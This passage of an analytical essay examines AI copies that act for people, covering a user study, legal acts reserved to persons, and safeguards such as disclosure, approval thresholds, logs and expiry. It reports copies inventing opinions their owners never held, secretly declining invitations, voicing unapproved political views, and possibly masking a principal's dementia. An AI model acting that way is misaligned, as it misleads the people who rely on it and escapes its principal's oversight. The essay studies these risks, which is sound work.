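Finally, there is a liability gap. When the work is late, Maya can blame the software company, the company can say the copy learned from her data, and her employer can blame both. The paper warns that people may take the blame for a system they didn't really control.

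This argument explains why no single remedy is enough, but it is about an imaginary worker and doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

The paper also compares three ways a client might receive the message "Friday works for us". If Maya signs it, it is her promise. If it is labeled as coming from her copy, it is closer to a guess about what she would promise, and the client should find out what the copy may agree to before relying on it. If the copy drafted it and Maya approved it, the client should be able to hold her to it as firmly as if she had typed it.

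The paper recommends labeling everything that a copy produced or "materially shaped". This seems too broad for business messages. If every email that software helped draft carried the same label, clients would soon ignore it, and they could no longer use it to tell Maya's promises from her copy's guesses. A label reading "Maya has not seen this message" would be more informative.

### What people would delegate

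Liu and colleagues showed 32 social media users descriptions of possible AI copies, covering eight uses in all. Fourteen people imagined owning a copy. The other 18 were friends of six of them, and each also chatted with a test copy of their friend for five minutes. All the participants were under 35. Most of the uses existed only as pictures and text, so the study is better evidence of what people say they want than of what they would do.

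Ten of the 14 owners saw value in delegating light, repetitive contact, such as having a copy react to friends' posts or introduce them to new professional contacts. The owners were more reluctant to use copies with close friends and family. They also didn't want a copy to post about subjects they knew little about, because the post might not reflect their opinions and everyone they knew could see it.

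The friends were less enthusiastic. Six of the 18 said they would be displeased to get this kind of attention from a copy, because it suggested that the owner wasn't making an effort. Friends reacted worst to a copy that secretly turned down invitations for its owner. They almost always wanted to know when they were talking to a copy, but owners were sometimes less keen to tell them. Owners therefore shouldn't decide alone when to disclose that a copy is being used.

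All the owners said they would take responsibility if a copy behaved badly, though they would also partly blame its developers. That promise would be harder to keep if the copy had caused someone to lose a $50,000 machine than when the likely harm is an awkward conversation.

When one friend asked a copy to name the worst film it had ever watched, it chose *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew that the owner had never seen it, but a stranger would have believed the answer. Liu and colleagues recommend that a copy express only sentiments its owner already has, but decide for itself how to carry out a task. Similarly, a manager in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* was comfortable with a copy "clarifying what's already there", but not with one "creating new responses".

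### Acts reserved to the person

The law already restricts some acts even when the delegate is human, and the reasons for those restrictions help show whether an AI stand-in should be allowed to perform them.

**Voting as a company director.** Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, doesn't let a director send someone else to vote at a board meeting. The ban applies even if the substitute would only cast a vote the director had already decided on, according to Harvard Business Services' *Directors Cannot Vote By Proxy at Board Meetings*. The Delaware Code does let shareholders vote by proxy. Shareholders are generally free to vote in their own interest, but a director decides on behalf of all of them and must use independent judgment (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014).

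Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. The National Law Review cites a 1915 Delaware case, *Lippman*, as holding that a director who lets a proxy vote breaches the duty of care. California Corporate & Securities Law's *May Directors Vote By Proxy* notes that a director who sends a proxy misses what the other directors say at the meeting. A director who is far away can still take part by phone or video, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025).

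An AI copy of a director could listen to the whole meeting and respond to new arguments, so the objection about missing information is weaker for a copy than for a vote fixed in advance. But the company is entitled to the director's own judgment, and a copy that usually agrees with her might still approve a merger she would have opposed.

Under English company law, a company's rules may let a director appoint an alternate, who can vote in the director's absence. The UK's model articles for public companies treat the alternate as a director who is liable for their own acts. A company can therefore accept someone else's judgment when that person is answerable for it, but an AI copy can't be answerable for its judgment.

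Sending a copy in a director's place could also leave a board unable to act. In Delaware, a board of seven normally needs four directors present. If three attend with a copy of the fourth, the board is one short, and its decisions may be invalid. The copy could still present a report, as the avatar of Wasabi's marketing chief did.

**Making a will.** In England and Wales, the Wills Act 1837 lets another person sign a will for its maker, but only in the maker's presence and at the maker's direction. Two witnesses must normally be present together when the maker signs or acknowledges the signature. Someone who holds a power of attorney can't make a will for the person who granted it, but a court can authorize a will for a person who has lost mental capacity.

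By the time anyone relies on a will, its maker can't explain or correct it. The formalities provide evidence of what she wanted and some protection against fraud and pressure. The need for them is strong when a copy is involved, because a relative could alter the copy's instructions or persuade it to produce a new version of the will. The copy could help to draft the will, but she should read and sign it herself. If her family asks the copy what she meant by a clause, they should treat the answer as a prediction rather than her own statement, however much it sounds like her.

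**Swearing an oath.** The US Federal Rules of Evidence require witnesses to promise to tell the truth, in a form designed to impress that duty on their conscience. Ordinary witnesses must also have personal knowledge of what they testify about, and a witness who lies can go to prison. A copy has only records and guesses about what its principal saw, and punishing it would make no sense. If the principal swore in advance that everything her copy said would be true, she would be vouching for statements she had not seen.

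Even a company, which can't take an oath, testifies through a human being. In a US civil lawsuit, it can choose who speaks for it, but that person has to prepare and then answer under oath. A copy might help its principal find old emails before she testifies, but she should still do the testifying herself.

**Voting in parliament.** Voters elect a particular person, who is supposed to consider the arguments and answer for each vote. Some parliaments nevertheless let a colleague vote for a member in certain circumstances. In the UK House of Commons, another MP can cast a vote for a member who is a new parent or seriously ill. From 2020 until January 2023, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through a colleague, who had to follow their exact instructions on each vote.

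The American exception let members miss the debate but left the decision with them. A copy that only passed on a member's "yes" would also leave the decision with the member, though a secure voting app would be simpler. A copy that chose between yes and no would take over the decision, even if it predicted most of the member's votes correctly. No parliament would let an experienced assistant vote for a member, though the assistant could probably predict the member's votes too.

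### Testing the limits

The cases suggest several limits on acts that the law doesn't require the person to do themselves. Each limit would have improved at least one of the deployments, but each also has a drawback.

Prior disclosure would have improved the Customers Bancorp call. Sidhu wanted to draw attention to the bank's use of AI, according to Burleigh (2026). Telling analysts at the start would have spoiled the surprise but still shown them the technology. The notice should also include whether the principal approved the words, which the Bolsonaro avatar's disclosure left out. Disclosure takes little effort, though a spoken notice needs repeating for people who join late.

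**Closed topics** would have kept AI Mark from giving an opinion on Iraq. But nobody can list every subject a politician has never spoken about, so it is safer to list the permitted topics and have the copy say "I don't know his view" about the rest. This makes the copy less useful, as Sewards found when he tightened AI Mark's limits. In medicine, silence can also be dangerous. If a pregnant woman reports a severe headache and blurred vision, Duan's copy shouldn't try to diagnose her, but it must tell her to get urgent care.

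**A ban on binding commitments** would have helped the packaging supplier in the earlier example if the manufacturer had announced it before the copy promised a renewal. It would also stop Maya's copy from accepting deadlines. But it would rule out some of the most popular uses in the manager-copy workshops, such as approving leave and expense claims. A company could reasonably allow these because the rules are clear, the sums are small and a manager can usually reverse a mistake.

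**Human approval above a threshold** is a way to allow such exceptions. One manager in the workshops imagined "pre-approved decision bands", within which her copy could tell the team whether she was comfortable with a decision. It would alert her to anything that needed her own authority. For payments, a company could estimate where to set the limit:

threshold = cost of one review ÷ share of requests that the copy wrongly approves

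Suppose reviewing a request takes five minutes of an executive's time, worth $25, and her AI stand-in wrongly approves 2% of requests. If each mistake loses the full amount and she would catch every mistake, a review pays for itself on requests above $1,250 ($25 ÷ 0.02). This formula assumes that nobody is trying to cheat. A thief who knows the limit will request $1,249 several times, so the stand-in also needs a limit on its total spending.

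A medical copy needs a symptom-based threshold for human review. Duan's patients would benefit from one, but the reviews could take up a lot of doctors' time. Qian reports that more than 500 doctors had copies on Ant's app by December 2025, and that these copies had answered over 27 million consultations, or roughly 54,000 per doctor. If 2% needed a ten-minute human review, each doctor would spend about 180 hours on reviews. Ant would probably need to pay other doctors to do much of this work.

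Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the principal doesn't fully understand what she is approving. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) describes a Wasabi marketing executive whose avatar addressed the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. An executive who doesn't read Japanese can check her English script but must rely on someone else to check the translation.

**Logs** showing who wrote the speech and who approved it would have made the dispute over the Bolsonaro avatar easier to settle. *Cognitive Digital Twins* recommends recording a copy's instructions, permissions and software version, along with any human approval. But logging reduces privacy. AI Mark's recordings could include a constituent's health problems, and an employee may not speak frankly to a copy of her boss if he can read every word. One compromise is to keep records of commitments for years but delete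 ordinary conversations after a few weeks. This would also delete some evidence of bad advice, so it would suit a workplace better than a medical app.

**Expiry** would have helped Anila Bisha, whose face the Albanian government kept using for Diella after her contract, by her account, had run out. A contract's end date doesn't shut off software, but if Diella had needed a new key from Bisha each year, it would have stopped working in January and the government would have had to negotiate with her. But expiry may also stop a useful service suddenly. Patients who rely on an AI copy of a doctor should get some warning, and a plainly labeled chatbot could take over.

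**A route to the real person** would have suited Lou Shipley's students at Harvard, but it can take up a lot of that person's time. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people who can't afford her fee to her AI double, according to The Star. If she had to meet all of them, she would probably stop offering the double. In some cases the route can lead to someone else. Almost any good, qualified obstetrician could see Duan's patients. An employee who wants to know whether Allaire will fund her project needs an answer from Allaire or someone he has authorized.

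### Death and incapacity

None of the principals in the table has died, and *Cognitive Digital Twins* leaves death and incapacity as open questions. Agency law gives a clearer starting point. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's death has much the same effect as revocation. Actual authority ends once the agent has notice, but apparent authority can last longer. A company that runs a copy of an executive who has died should therefore switch it off quickly and tell the people who used it.

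The NO FAKES Act and the Danish draft would both protect a likeness after death, and a family could license an avatar of a dead relative. But the family can't know what she would have thought about later events, and she can no longer correct what the avatar says. The avatar could still quote her past statements with their dates, but it shouldn't offer new opinions as hers. If Duan died, Ant could keep the medical content in an ordinary chatbot and have other doctors update it.

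Incapacity is harder because it can be gradual, and a copy might hide it. Suppose a chief executive develops dementia while her copy keeps answering employees in her usual confident style. Staff would have less reason to suspect that she had changed. People can prepare by giving someone a lasting or durable power of attorney, which stays valid after they lose the ability to decide. The person they choose can respond to new circumstances and has legal duties to them. Even then, under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody can vote in an election or consent to marriage for them. A copy that only predicts what its principal would have wanted shouldn't have wider powers than a human with power of attorney.

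A practical safeguard is to make the principal renew the copy's permission every 30 days, using a device that the copy can't control. If she died or became unable to renew it, the copy would stop within 30 days, and after about 15 on average. It would also stop if she forgot, and a relative who knew her PIN could keep it running. For copies that affect people's health or money, the renewal period should be shorter, and someone should be responsible for switching the copy off as soon as they learn that the principal has died or can't renew it.

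The rule for switching off a stand-in should depend on whether the person it represents can still make decisions, not on whether she can speak. Someone with motor neurone disease may lose her voice but still choose every word her synthetic voice says. Switching it off would silence her for no good reason.

The same distinction helps with principals whom other people have cut off. If Bolsonaro couldn't have authorized the avatar, as his lawyers said, a rule that a copy must stop when its principal can't approve its words would have prevented the speech, even without a court order. But a government could abuse such a rule by isolating an opponent. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played a speech in an AI version of his voice and said the speech was based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. If Khan did supply and approve the words, the copy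 was speaking for him, whereas Bolsonaro's was not if his lawyers were right.
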